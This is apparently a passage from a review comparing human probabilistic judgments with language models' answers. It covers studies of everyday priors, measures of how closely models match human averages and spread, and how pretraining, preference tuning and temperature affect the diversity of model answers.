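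The spread in the answers rules out the possibility that every student held the true prior and reported the median of the posterior, because all the students who saw the same question would then have given the same number. But each student gave only one answer, so there is no way to separate variance between people from variance within a person. Although Mozer and colleagues attributed the spread to differences in what people remembered, students would have disagreed about as much if they had all known the whole distribution and each had drawn one answer at random from the posterior.

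The good fit with two instances also doesn't show that people know only two. Under MinK, recalling more instances makes predictions worse. A person who recalls thousands of films will always recall one that earned barely more than $40 million, and so will predict that the new film is about to stop earning. Large values of k were therefore bound to fit badly, whatever people knew. When Mozer and colleagues tried related rules that approach Bayesian inference as k grows, the number of instances made less difference to the fit.

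### Chains run within one person

In *The Wisdom of Individuals*, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) tested the two accounts by asking each person the same kind of question many times. They recruited 35 people at universities in Western Australia and Louisiana. Each person completed a chain of 20 trials for each of eight quantities, and the software shuffled the chains together into one sequence of 160 questions.

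MinK implies that these chains soon get stuck on one answer. Suppose a woman remembers two men, who died at 70 and 89, and the first question is about a man of 83. She discards the 70 and answers 89. The software then picks a new age at random between 0 and her last answer, 89. About one time in five it is over 70, and she says 89 again. Otherwise both memories qualify, and she gives the smaller one, 70. After that, the software can never show her an age above 70, so she says 70 for the rest of the chain. Everyone would get stuck this way, though at different numbers. In simulations with two instances, at least 94% of the chains gave a constant answer after ten trials, except for film takings, where 77% did.

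Under the Bayesian account, people's answers continue to depend on the question. For each person and quantity, Lewandowsky and colleagues plotted the last ten answers against the starting values and fitted a straight line. A slope of zero means the starting value made no difference. Random slips would scatter the answers around a flat line but would not, on average, tilt it.

They also pooled the last ten answers from all 35 people into one distribution for each quantity and measured how far it was from each model's prediction. The errors below are root-mean-square differences between the observed and predicted quantiles, in the units shown.

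| Quantity | Error, Bayesian | Error, MinK with two instances | Mean slope | People with a slope of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film takings ($ million) | 34.59 | 125.15 | 0.86 | 1 of 35 |
| Poem length (lines) | 3.56 | 2.86 | 0.65 | 3 of 35 |
| Lifespan (years) | 7.42 | 6.43 | 0.22 | 9 of 35 |
| Pharaoh's reign (years) | 3.33 | 16.85 | 0.82 | 3 of 35 |
| Film running time (minutes) | 10.74 | 18.55 | 0.13 | 16 of 35 |
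| Cake baking time (minutes) | 6.97 | 10.92 | 0.22 | 5 of 35 |

The average error was 11.1 for the Bayesian model and 30.1 for MinK. These averages combine errors measured in dollars, lines and years, and film takings dominate them. Without films, the averages fall to 6.4 and 11.1. The Bayesian model's average is still lower, but by a smaller margin, and MinK is slightly closer for poems and lifespans.

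The comparison also favoured the Bayesian model because Lewandowsky and colleagues computed its predictions from the starting values that participants saw, which depended on the participants' own earlier answers. If people estimated long reigns for pharaohs, the software showed them longer reigns, which raised the Bayesian predictions too. For MinK, the researchers used the distribution that its chains eventually settle on, which contains no such information about the participants.

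The slopes are better evidence because they come from individuals and do not depend on either calculation. For film takings, 34 of the 35 people gave higher answers when the starting value was higher, well past the point where MinK predicts that nearly all of them would repeat one number. The exceptions are mostly in lifespans and running times, where a Bayesian would also give nearly constant answers until the starting value approached the average.

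Lewandowsky and colleagues refuted the idea that each person relies on a small, fixed store of instances. The result applies to more than the MinK rule. Someone who averaged all the stored instances above the starting value would also end up repeating one number, and someone who picked among them at random could give only a few different answers.

It is harder to say how well any one person knew the distributions. A positive slope shows that a person's answers responded to the question, but many different priors would produce one. For pharaohs, a person who reports the median would have a slope of 1 under either the true distribution or the students' inflated version of it. The reported test statistics imply that people's slopes had a standard deviation of about 0.76 around their mean of 0.82. Some of that is noise, since each slope rests on only ten answers, but the data are also consistent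 with people holding quite different priors. The close match to the true distributions, which gave the paper its title, comes from combining the answers of 35 people.

### A few fresh samples each time

Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment could not rule out one kind of sparse memory. A person might store many instances but retrieve only a few for each question, and different ones each time. If the person weights each total T in proportion to 1/T, so that larger totals count less, the answers approximate random draws from the posterior, and the chains look just like those of a full Bayesian.

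In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) argued that people generally do something like this, and that it makes sense when thinking takes time. They considered a choice between two options, where the probability that the better-supported option is right is equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 100%. A person who works out the whole posterior is right 75% of the time on average. By their formula, a person who draws one possible outcome from the posterior and acts on it is right 67% of the time, and a person who draws three and goes with the majority is right 70% of the time.

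Suppose each draw takes one second, acting takes five, and a right choice earns a point while a wrong one loses a point. One draw per decision then earns 200 points an hour on average, while three draws earn only 180, because the extra accuracy doesn't make up for the lost time. Vul and colleagues found that one draw was best under this scoring whenever acting took less than about ten times as long as a draw. This makes it reasonable to take few draws, although it is not direct evidence that people do so.

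The direct evidence comes from the spread of answers. In the 2006 student data, people's answers to a question were distributed much like the posterior instead of clustering around its median, except that answers about lifespans were closer together than the posterior implied. But the power-law calculation shows that fixed memories can produce a similar spread, so the within-person chains are needed to rule out that explanation.

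Vul and colleagues also described an experiment in which participants learned to sort objects into two categories and then sorted new ones. A Bayesian model that weighed every possible sorting rule predicted almost perfectly what share of people would put each object in category A, but it poorly predicted individuals' patterns of answers across seven test objects. Most people seemed to have settled on one or a few rules and applied them throughout.

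Two groups can have the same average for every object even when their members answer very differently. Suppose, as a simplified case, that there are only two rules, one that puts all seven objects in A and one that puts them all in B, and the evidence favours the first by 60% to 40%. If each person picks one rule with those probabilities and sticks to it, 60% of people choose A for each object, and each person's seven answers all agree. If each person instead chooses afresh for every object, with a 60% chance of A each time, 60% of people still choose A for each object, but only about 3% of people give seven answers that all agree.

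How long a draw lasts therefore matters. The people in the category experiment seem to have kept their rule for the whole test, so the differences between them looked stable within that session. To find out whether each person would settle on the same rule again, researchers would have to retest them after they had forgotten it and relearned the categories. In the everyday predictions, people's answers kept changing with the questions, as they would if each answer were a new draw.

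All of these accounts can produce medians close to the Bayesian prediction. They differ in where the variance comes from:

| What each person does | Differences between people's long-run answers | Variation when one person gets the same question again |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the distribution and reports the posterior median | None | None |
| Knows the distribution and makes one random draw from the posterior | None | Large |
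| Relies on the same two remembered instances every time | Large | None |
| Has a large store and retrieves a few new instances every time | Small, if the stores are alike | Large |

### What the human priors leave out when they are compared with a model's

A language model whose answers matched the 2006 medians would fit every row of that table equally well. Matching the averages would not show whether the model resembled a person who knows the whole distribution, a person who remembers two films, or no person at all. A researcher who keeps only the averages discards the table's last two columns, which contain the evidence for distinguishing these possibilities.

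Whether comparing whole distributions avoids this problem depends on how the researchers built the human distribution. Zhu and Griffiths took their human graphs for the everyday quantities from Lewandowsky and colleagues, and each graph pools the last ten answers of 35 people. GPT-4's chains, by contrast, all ran on one system.

The variance of a pooled prior has two parts:

pooled variance = average variance of one person's prior + variance of people's prior means

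Suppose the pooled human prior for lifespans is a bell curve with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 16, so its variance is 256. Everyone might hold that prior. Or each person's prior might be a bell curve half as wide, with a standard deviation of 8 and a variance of 64, while people's means follow a bell curve centred on 75 with a variance of 192. The pooled curve is identical in both cases, because 64 and 192 add up to 256.

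The same bell curve comes from two very different groups of people. In the first group, everyone gives a man about a 27% chance of living past 85. In the second, a person whose mean is 61 thinks it almost impossible, and a person whose mean is 89 thinks it likely. If GPT-4's chains produced this curve, the model would match the prior of every person in the first group but no one in the second, because it would be twice as uncertain as any of them. The disagreement among the people in the second group would have become uncertainty in the model. If the model always gave the same answer to the same question, the spread would instead come from the random ages that the software drew.

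This worry applies to the pharaoh question, which produced much more variation among the students in 2006 than any other question. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggested that people started from the reigns of modern monarchs and adjusted by some uncertain amount. If different people adjust by different amounts, the pooled prior will be wider than most individual ones. GPT-4's better knowledge of ancient Egypt may explain why the typical reign in its prior differed from people's, but pooling could account for part of any difference in width.

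Zhu and Griffiths proposed using language models' priors as surrogates for human ones, at least as a starting hypothesis for research. For a question about the population as a whole, such as how often people's guesses will exceed some value, a pooled distribution may be the right one to imitate. Someone who wants to know how one person will answer, or how sure that person is, needs to separate the variance within each person's answers from the variance between people. Lewandowsky and colleagues' design could be used to estimate both roughly, since each participant gave ten late answers per quantity, but the published graphs don't distinguish the 35 people.

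## How closely models match average judgments and how little they vary

The experiments on priors covered only a few quantities. Broader comparisons show how close models' averages come to people's across many kinds of judgment, and how much less the models' answers vary. In one of the earliest comparisons, researchers found the lack of variation by accident.

In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) used 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments with thousands of people. They ran each study about 1,000 times on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model often called GPT-3.5, at temperature 1, and planned to analyse each run as if it were a participant.

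Park and colleagues could not analyze six of the 14 studies because at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a question that the analysis depended on. They called this the "correct answer" effect, since the model answered questions of taste, politics and morals as uniformly as if each had one correct answer. Every run preferred a kiss from a film star to $50, a choice that split the Many Labs 2 participants 51% to 49%. Every run also chose to travel to a distant shop for a discount, whether on a cheap item or an expensive one. Among people, 49% would travel for the cheap item and 32% for the expensive one.

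When a question has only two options, a model that matches the average also matches the spread, because if a share p of people choose one option, the variance of their choices is p(1 − p). A model that always chooses the same option gets both wrong if people are divided. On a rating scale that includes 50, a model that always answers 50 can still match the average of a divided group if that average is 50.

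GPT-3.5's answers could be almost identical from run to run and still depend on the order of the options. Asked for its political orientation, it chose "strongly conservative" in 99.6% of runs when that option came last. When Park and colleagues reversed the order, it chose "strongly liberal" in 99.3% of runs. Of the nine uniform answers they tested this way, six stayed the same in at least 90% of runs after the reversal. Describing a different person in each prompt did not always add variety. With random combinations of age, race, religion and education, all 982 answers were still that it was wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others.

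GPT-3.5 reproduced three of the original findings from the eight studies that Park and colleagues could analyse. It also reproduced three of the Many Labs 2 findings, though not exactly the same three. Many Labs 2, which used human participants, reproduced only four of the eight original findings, so GPT-3.5 should not be expected to reproduce all eight.

The lack of variation also distorted some of the effects that GPT-3.5 reproduced. People tend to judge an expensive scarf a more generous gift than a cheap coat. Psychologists often measure such effects with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of answers within each group. For this effect, d was 0.78 in Many Labs 2 and 9.25 in GPT-3.5. If the model's two averages had differed by as much as people's, a spread about one-twelfth as wide would produce that figure.

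### How close the averages come

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but *CogGym* covers 50 newer models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, and 258 experiments from 100 published papers. Most concern common-sense judgments, such as who is to blame for a bad outcome or what a character in a story knows. The researchers gave each model the same instructions and materials as the original participants, ran every trial ten times, and compared the model's average answers with people's.

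Their measure of fit is R², the squared correlation between the two sets of averages within an experiment. It is 1 if the averages lie exactly on a straight line and 0 if they are unrelated. R² is more lenient than requiring the averages to be equal, because a model that rates everything 20 points too high can still score 1. So can a model whose averages are too extreme at both ends, like the one that rated sentences with "even" and "only". For multiple-choice questions, the model's average is the share of runs that chose each option, so a model that always picks the same option loses some fit because its answers don't vary.

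No model can be expected to reach 1, because the human averages contain noise. The researchers estimated a ceiling from split-half reliability, which measures how well the averages from two random halves of the participants agree. Each half's averages are noisier than the full sample's because they come from fewer people. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this by converting a correlation of r between the halves into 2r/(1 + r) for the full sample. For example, a correlation of 0.90 becomes 0.95, which gives an R² of 0.90.

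| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ceiling | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Best model | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score in all three columns, but its match to human averages is only partial. In text experiments, its averages account for a little under three-fifths of the variation in people's averages from question to question, whereas a second sample of people would account for more than nine-tenths.

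The video gap is wider than the table shows. The ceilings come only from experiments with enough individual human answers to split, while the model scores cover all the experiments that could be run on the models. On the experiments used for the ceilings, the best text score was almost the same, at 0.60, but the best video score was only 0.23.

The researchers also repeated 15 randomly chosen experiments with new participants. The new participants' average judgments matched the original ones with an average R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini's. In three of the 15 experiments, Gemini was slightly closer to the original participants than the new participants were. In one of the video experiments, Gemini's R² was 0.15 and the new participants' was 0.82. A model's average fit therefore combines experiments where the model could nearly replace a new sample with others where it fails almost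 completely.

Better reasoning does not seem to explain why models fit people's judgments badly. Only 11 of the experiments reported accuracy, but in those, people were right 79% of the time and Gemini 73%, and Gemini's fit tended to be better where its accuracy was higher relative to people's. Some of the worst misses look like misreadings. In one experiment, participants saw pirates land on an island and walk straight to the place where they dug, passing close to a map without picking it up. People inferred that the pirates already knew where the treasure was, with an average rating of 82 out of 100. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 28 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 36, and GPT-5.2 wrongly described the pirates as making a detour to fetch the map.

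Larger models match people's averages better. Among models whose weights are public, the correlation between size and fit on text was 0.81. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series, R² on text rose from 0.12 with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 0.30 with 4 billion, 0.35 with 9 billion and 0.49 with 35 billion. Once the researchers took size into account, newer public models were reliably closer to people on video but not on text or images. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.52 on text, and the much newer GPT-5.2 scored 0.51.

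Training on human answers did not guarantee a better fit. Centaur, which other researchers had made by training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on data from behavioural experiments, scored 0.42 on text, below the 0.48 of the ordinary instruction-following version of the same Llama model.

Another way to judge a model's averages is to ask how many real people it would take to estimate the human average equally well. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) simulated each participant using that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Across 164 new outcomes, the simulated average differed from the human one by a mean of 0.352 human standard deviations. Peng and colleagues note that averaging about ten people's answers would give a similar error.

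*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) applies the same idea to some of the newest models, which estimated the percentage of people who would choose each answer to a survey question. Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were worth 23.2 real respondents and GPT-6.1 Sol's were worth 20.3, compared with 5.7 for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. For four leading models, the errors of two separate runs correlated at between 0.92 and 0.96, and averaging the runs improved on the better one by only 1% to 3%. The remaining error was almost all systematic, so sampling more answers would not remove it.

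### How much one model's answers vary

In *CogGym*, repeated runs of Claude Opus recovered 10% of the human variability, compared with 14% for Google's Gemma 4, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 72% for GPT-5.2. A better match to people's averages didn't go with a better match to their variability. Claude Opus 4.7 fit the averages on text slightly better than GPT-5.2 (0.55 against 0.51), but its answers varied far less.

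These percentages compare how much one model varies between runs with how much a whole group of people varies, but the closest human equivalent is how much one person's answers vary when the same questions are repeated. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) analysed a survey that had put the same questions to the same people twice, usually about four weeks apart. Noise that did not repeat made up 38.8% of the variance around each question's average, so its standard deviation was about 62% of the group's. The questions differ from those in *CogGym*, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Claude Opus varied much less than one person would, while GPT-5.2 may have varied more.

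More variation in a model's answers does not always make them more humanlike. When Gemini answered the pirate question, some runs described the scene correctly and gave ratings of 80 to 85, while others misunderstood the picture and gave ratings of 20 to 30. A histogram of those ratings would show two clusters that could be mistaken for a humanlike difference in judgment.

Other studies have found the same narrowness with different materials. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) used short descriptions of people and situations and sampled each model's judgment of each description 200 times. Models trained to follow instructions varied less than people did. Base models, which lack that training, were less consistent, but they also gave many more invalid answers, so their extra variation is hard to interpret.

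In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations*, 100 people gave an average of 38.4 different first associations per cue word. Over 100 repetitions per word, Mistral averaged 14.5, Llama 6.8 and Qwen 1.4. The models that varied least generally gave the associations most typical of people, so a researcher who chose among these three for typical answers would tend to pick one with very little variety.

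*Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) compared the spread of human and model ratings item by item. The models' ratings varied less overall, and the items on which they varied most were not reliably the ones on which people disagreed. Scaling up the models' spread by a constant factor would therefore not reproduce the human pattern.

*Beyond Averages* (2026) repeated a consumer survey with language models, varying the brands on offer and their promotions. Several models tracked how people's brand choices shifted between conditions, with correlations above 0.85. For the quantity people would buy, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.77. But a baseline that used the overall human distribution of quantities for every condition matched the human distributions better than any model did. The models' answers varied too little, which hurt their match more than adjusting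 the average to each condition helped it.

### Describing a spread without showing it

Models can provide more information about human disagreement than their own answers do. In a separate test, *CogGym* told each model to estimate how a group of people would answer, rather than to answer as one participant. The model returned either a probability for each option or a set of values with their probabilities.

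For rating scales, the researchers measured how far the probability would have to move to turn the model's distribution into people's, as a fraction of the scale. In the invented group where half say 20 and half say 80, a model that always answers 50 has a distance of 0.30, because all of the probability has to move 30 points. A model whose stated distribution is half at 20 and half at 80 has a distance of zero. For multiple-choice questions, they used a different measure that also runs from 0 to 1.

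| Distance from the human distribution | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten sampled answers (median) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, stated distribution (median) | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Every answer equally likely (mean) | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| One half of the participants against the other (mean) | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Gemini's sampled answers were about as far from people's as a flat distribution, which gives every answer the same probability whatever the question. This is partly because there were only ten sampled answers, and even ten real people's answers would differ somewhat from the full group's. Gemini's stated distributions were much closer, and they did better than the sampled answers in 91% of text experiments, 88% of image experiments and 78% of video experiments. They were still about twice as far from the human distribution as two halves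 of the human sample were from each other, and more than three times as far for video.

The two tests measure different abilities. A model that accurately states the distribution of people's answers can predict how much they disagree, which is useful to a researcher who asks for it. But a customer who asks the same model to settle a dispute normally gets one answer, with no indication of whether people would agree on it.

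### Ownership disputes in detail

Xiao and colleagues looked more closely at disagreement in their ownership task. They wrote 42 scenarios in Chinese, each with two to four people or groups who had some claim to an object, an animal or another kind of property. The 108 participants answered every scenario once, and each of the 24 model configurations answered every scenario five times. Most of the models date from 2025 or 2026.

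Xiao and colleagues measured the similarity of two answers as the share of the 100 points that both gave to the same claimants. For example, an answer that gives 70 points to one claimant and 30 to another has a similarity of 0.70 with an answer that gives all 100 points to the first. The average similarity was 0.700 between two people, 0.698 between a person and a model, and 0.829 between two models.

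A model could be as similar to a person as another person is, even if it always gave the same answer. If the ratings in the earlier 20/80 group are points for one of two claimants, two different people in it are 33 points apart on average, because each person agrees with four of the other nine and is 60 points from the remaining five. A model that always gives 50 is 30 points from everyone, so it is closer to the people than they are, on average, to one another. In any group, some fixed answer is at least as close to the members, on average, as they are to each other.

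If people's answers followed a bell curve and a model always gave the average, its answers would typically be about 30% closer to a person's than another person's would be. The models' answers varied very little but were only about as close to people's answers as people's were to one another, which suggests that the models' averages differed from people's in some scenarios. Xiao and colleagues did find such differences. In one scenario, someone inherits a remote cottage, and a person who believes it abandoned lives there and repairs it for many years. People largely agreed with one another, and so did the models, but people's answers centred on 89 points for the heir, while the models' centred on 45.

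Xiao and colleagues compared the variation using the 18 main patterns of difference among people's answers across all the scenarios. These patterns together accounted for 80% of the human variance. Models varied less than people along all 18, and their total variance was 32.6% of the human variance.

This figure pools every run of every configuration, so it includes both one model's run-to-run variance and the differences between models. Xiao and colleagues also found that, across all 42 scenarios, answers from different configurations were about 1.8 times as far apart as answers from repeated runs of the same configuration. Because variance scales with the square of distance, run-to-run variance would be roughly 30% of the pooled model variance, or about a tenth of the human variance. This is an approximation, because the 1.8 is an average of distances and covers all the variation, not just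 the 18 main patterns. Still, a company that deploys one of these models would get variance closer to a tenth of the human level than to a third.

### Where people split into camps

Xiao and colleagues then sorted the answers to each scenario into three patterns, separately for people and for the pooled models.

| Pattern of answers | Scenarios, people | Scenarios, models |
|---|---|---|
| One shared judgment | 18 | 28 |
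| Distinct camps | 14 | 5 |
| Scattered, with no clear groups | 10 | 9 |

People and models never both formed camps in the same scenario. In the 14 scenarios where people formed camps, the models shared one judgment in 11 and were scattered in three. Stricter rules for models may account for part of the difference in the number of camps, since a camp of models also had to include several configurations and reappear when the researchers divided the configurations into subsets. But these rules would not explain why models so often agreed on a single answer where people divided.

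That answer sometimes fell within a cluster of human answers, as with the forged sword, and sometimes between clusters, as with the shared tent. In a scenario about a phone number mistakenly reassigned to a new user, people's answers formed three clusters, at 0, 50 and 100 points for the first user. The models' answers centred on 25, halfway between the clusters at 0 and 50.

Models also disagreed about a case on which people mostly agreed. One person uncovers a piece of amber on a beach, a wave carries it off before they can pick it up, and someone else later finds it. Human answers centred on giving the later finder all 100 points. The models formed two groups, centred on 40 and 70 points for the finder, so both gave the first person a substantial share that most people did not think they deserved. A researcher who saw only the models' answers would have misjudged both how many disputes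 divide people and which ones do.

### How the averages shift between related cases

Some scenarios were variations on the same conflict, so Xiao and colleagues could compare how people's and models' average judgments changed. In one set, someone supplies a material and another person makes something from it: a rabbit from grass, a sword from iron or a necklace from gold. Another set varied how far other people recognised a later holder as the owner. A third comparison replaced a companion robot with a plant that one person had cared for.

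| Change between scenarios | Whose share | Change in people's average | Change in models' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| From grass to gold | The maker | −43.1 | −21.0 |
| From less to more public recognition | The later holder | −3.6 | +16.4 |
| From companion robot to plant | The caregiver | +11.4 | −4.3 |

Moving from grass to gold reduced the maker's share for both people and models, but by only half as much for models. The two changes differ by 22 points, so the models' average must have been at least 11 points away from people's in at least one of the two scenarios. In the other two rows, the models' average moved in the opposite direction from people's.

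The results show that models can match human judgments well in one dispute and poorly in another that looks very similar. They do not show that models are less sensitive to value itself, because the scenarios in each set differ in more than one respect. A gold necklace differs from a grass rabbit in its use and in the skill it takes to make, as well as in the value of the material.

A distinction that models share with people can weaken in models when the setting changes. When a couple separated, people and models both gave more to a partner who had cared for a dog than to one who had used an ordinary object, and the difference was similar in size. When someone had found a lost dog or object and kept it for years, people still distinguished strongly between the dog and the object, but models did so much less. All the human participants were recruited in China, and people elsewhere might respond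 differently to the change in setting.

### Cases where models vary as much as people

Low variation is common, but a few comparisons have found models whose answers vary as much as people's or more. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt match. In the 20/80 group, two answers drawn at random with replacement match half the time, whereas two answers from a model that always answers 50 always match. Dividing the model's chance by the group's gives a ratio of 2. A ratio below 1 means the model's answers are more varied than people's.

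Skobelev and colleagues tested four small models, two of them from Qwen's 2026 series, on questions from three large social surveys. Three of the models repeated themselves more than people did, with typical ratios of model to human repetition between 1.6 and 2.9. For solutions to programming problems, the researchers measured structural similarity instead of exact repetition, and the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. At the lower end, a model's programs differed from one another more than human programmers' did.

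Skobelev and colleagues then trained the models further on human answers, and the ratios moved towards 1 from both directions. They also proved a limit on the mismatch. If p is the human distribution, q is the model's, and C is the chance that two answers agree, then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly q predicts answers drawn from p. If the divergence is 0.01, the two chances of agreement can differ by at most 0.1. The answers of a model that has learned the human distribution well must therefore vary nearly as much as people's do, so language models need not give narrow answers. This result does not apply to questions on which a model has not learned the human distribution.

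*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found another exception, in style rather than judgment. Across 67 language features, the models varied less than people in four of five kinds of text but more in the fifth, a collection of spoken British English.

GPT-3, an old model, comes closest to matching how much people's opinions vary. Ahn and colleagues examined the answers it had predicted for more than 4,000 participants in an American election survey, given a description of each person. On four attitude questions, the typical spread of the predictions was 99% of the human spread. This variation came from changing the description, not from asking the model the same thing repeatedly. In three other datasets with newer models, the figures were 63%, 58% and 49%. Even in the election survey, GPT-3 predicted individuals' answers slightly less accurately than a method that used the average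 answer of the other participants, scoring 75.3 against 76.6 out of 100.

Ahn and colleagues also compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 before and after other researchers had trained it on participants' earlier survey answers. On new studies with the same pool of people, the typical spread of its predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But the correlation between its averages and people's fell from 0.77 to 0.59, and the typical gap between those averages more than doubled, from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

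## Why asking one model many times is not like asking many people

How much a language model's answers vary depends on what developers train it to do. They first train it to predict text, which should preserve the disagreements among the people who wrote the text. They then train it to give answers that people prefer, which tends to remove those disagreements.

### Predicting text preserves disagreement

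The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which simply continues whatever text it gets. Developers adjust the model to reduce its average loss. The loss on each piece of text is −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to that piece beforehand. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the standard result:

average loss = KL(p‖q) + constant

Here p is the distribution of what people wrote, and KL is the divergence that Skobelev and colleagues used in their limit on mismatched variety. The constant doesn't depend on the model. Since the divergence is zero only when q equals p, the best possible model gives each continuation the same probability that it has under p.

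Suppose 80% of the people who write about a question say yes and 20% say no. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50, using natural logarithms. A model that gives each answer 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. A model that gives "yes" 0.99 has an average loss of 0.93, because its loss is 4.6 whenever a writer says no. Exaggerating the majority this much therefore leads to a higher loss than treating both answers as equally likely. Sampling the model with the lowest loss repeatedly would produce "yes" on about 80% of runs, as if each run had picked a writer at random.

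*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that this match should extend from single pieces of text to the meanings of whole answers, provided the model can tell from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. But the model would match the people who wrote its training text, whose views may be split differently from the public's. The argument also covers only models trained only to predict text, and most people use models that have had further training.

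### Rewarding preferred answers narrows the spread

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to give any answer a numerical reward. Developers then adjust the language model to earn high rewards. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximising reward alone would leave a model that gives only the highest-scoring answer, even if the runner-up scored almost as well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and a number called β sets the size of the penalty. The best model under this combined objective follows

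new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

This has the same form as Bayes's rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A small β makes the evidence strong. Here is the calculation for three possible answers when β is 0.25:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| exp(reward/β) | 54.6 | 7.4 | 1 |
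| Old probability × exp(reward/β) | 27.3 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| New probability | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The first answer was already the most common before training, but two runs of the model would agree only 38% of the time, compared with 85% after training.

The formula doesn't always narrow the spread. If all three rewards were equal, the probabilities would stay the same. If the rewards were 0, 0.1 and 0.2, slightly higher for the rarer answers, the new probabilities would be 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, more even than before. Narrowing is likely in practice because β is usually small and raters tend to prefer conventional answers. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that raters favour answers that are already likely under a base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

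Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) show in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that if a share p of raters prefer one answer to another, the usual method of fitting rewards makes the two answers' rewards differ by log(p/(1 − p)). The formula then raises the ratio of supporters to opponents to the power 1/β. They report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, a β of 0.1 would turn an 80/20 split among raters into a ratio of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, and a 55/45 split into 88/12.

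These figures describe the result of perfect training, which a real model may not reach. Some of the disagreement that training removes is also noise. In one widely used set of comparisons, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this may be random error. A developer who wants a reliable assistant has good reason to average out that noise, but the formula removes lasting differences of opinion in the same way.

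### Base models and their tuned versions

The theory predicts that a base model's answers will vary more than those of the assistant made from it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this by putting a distribution in the prompt, such as 70% A and 30% B, and asking for one random draw. They repeated each request 200 times and measured the total variation distance between the results and the target, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two match.

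| Model family | Base model's distance | Tuned model's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

These are averages over five targets, and the tuned Llama model was better than its base on one of them, the 70/30 split. The base models weren't good at random draws either.

Preference training cannot be the whole explanation. The gap also appeared in Mistral, whose developers describe its tuning as supervised training on example answers, without reinforcement learning from human feedback. In OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage of its training, the distance rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Training on example answers uses the same loss as pretraining, so it should reproduce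 whatever variety the examples contain, which is little if they mostly give one polished answer to each kind of request.

Not all extra training has this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 that its developers trained further on code and other ordinary text had a distance of 0.17, slightly better than the base model's.

Studies using less artificial tasks than drawing from a distribution in a prompt also suggest that tuning makes a model's answers less varied. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) found that base models continued Reddit conversations in more varied ways than their tuned versions. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), ten answers to the same question fell into an average of 9.3 groups for the base version of Qwen3 14B and 3.6 for the tuned version. However, the grouping relied on shared word pairs, so answers that made the same point in different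 words could count as different. The questions also had correct answers, so a good model should often give the same answer each time.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models' answers vary on the questions where people's answers vary. It compared 13 base models with their tuned versions on questions from 20 collections of surveys and experiments, using a score on which 100 is a perfect match to the distribution of human answers and zero is no better than treating all options as equally likely. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit was smaller on questions where people were more divided, and on the most divided questions tuning made the match worse.

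Hu and colleagues asked the tuned models to state a distribution but read the base models' probabilities directly, so part of the difference between them may come from the method. A model that spreads its probability evenly also has an advantage on divided questions, because people's answers to those are spread almost evenly too. The best base model scored only 15.9 overall, so base models seem to be better at preserving variety than at predicting which questions divide people.

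### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature restores some of the lost spread. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature of 2 therefore replaces each probability with its square root before rescaling. In the three-answer example, this changes 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01 to about 0.72, 0.20 and 0.08. The first answer is still far more common than its original 0.50, and returning it to that level would take a temperature of about 5.

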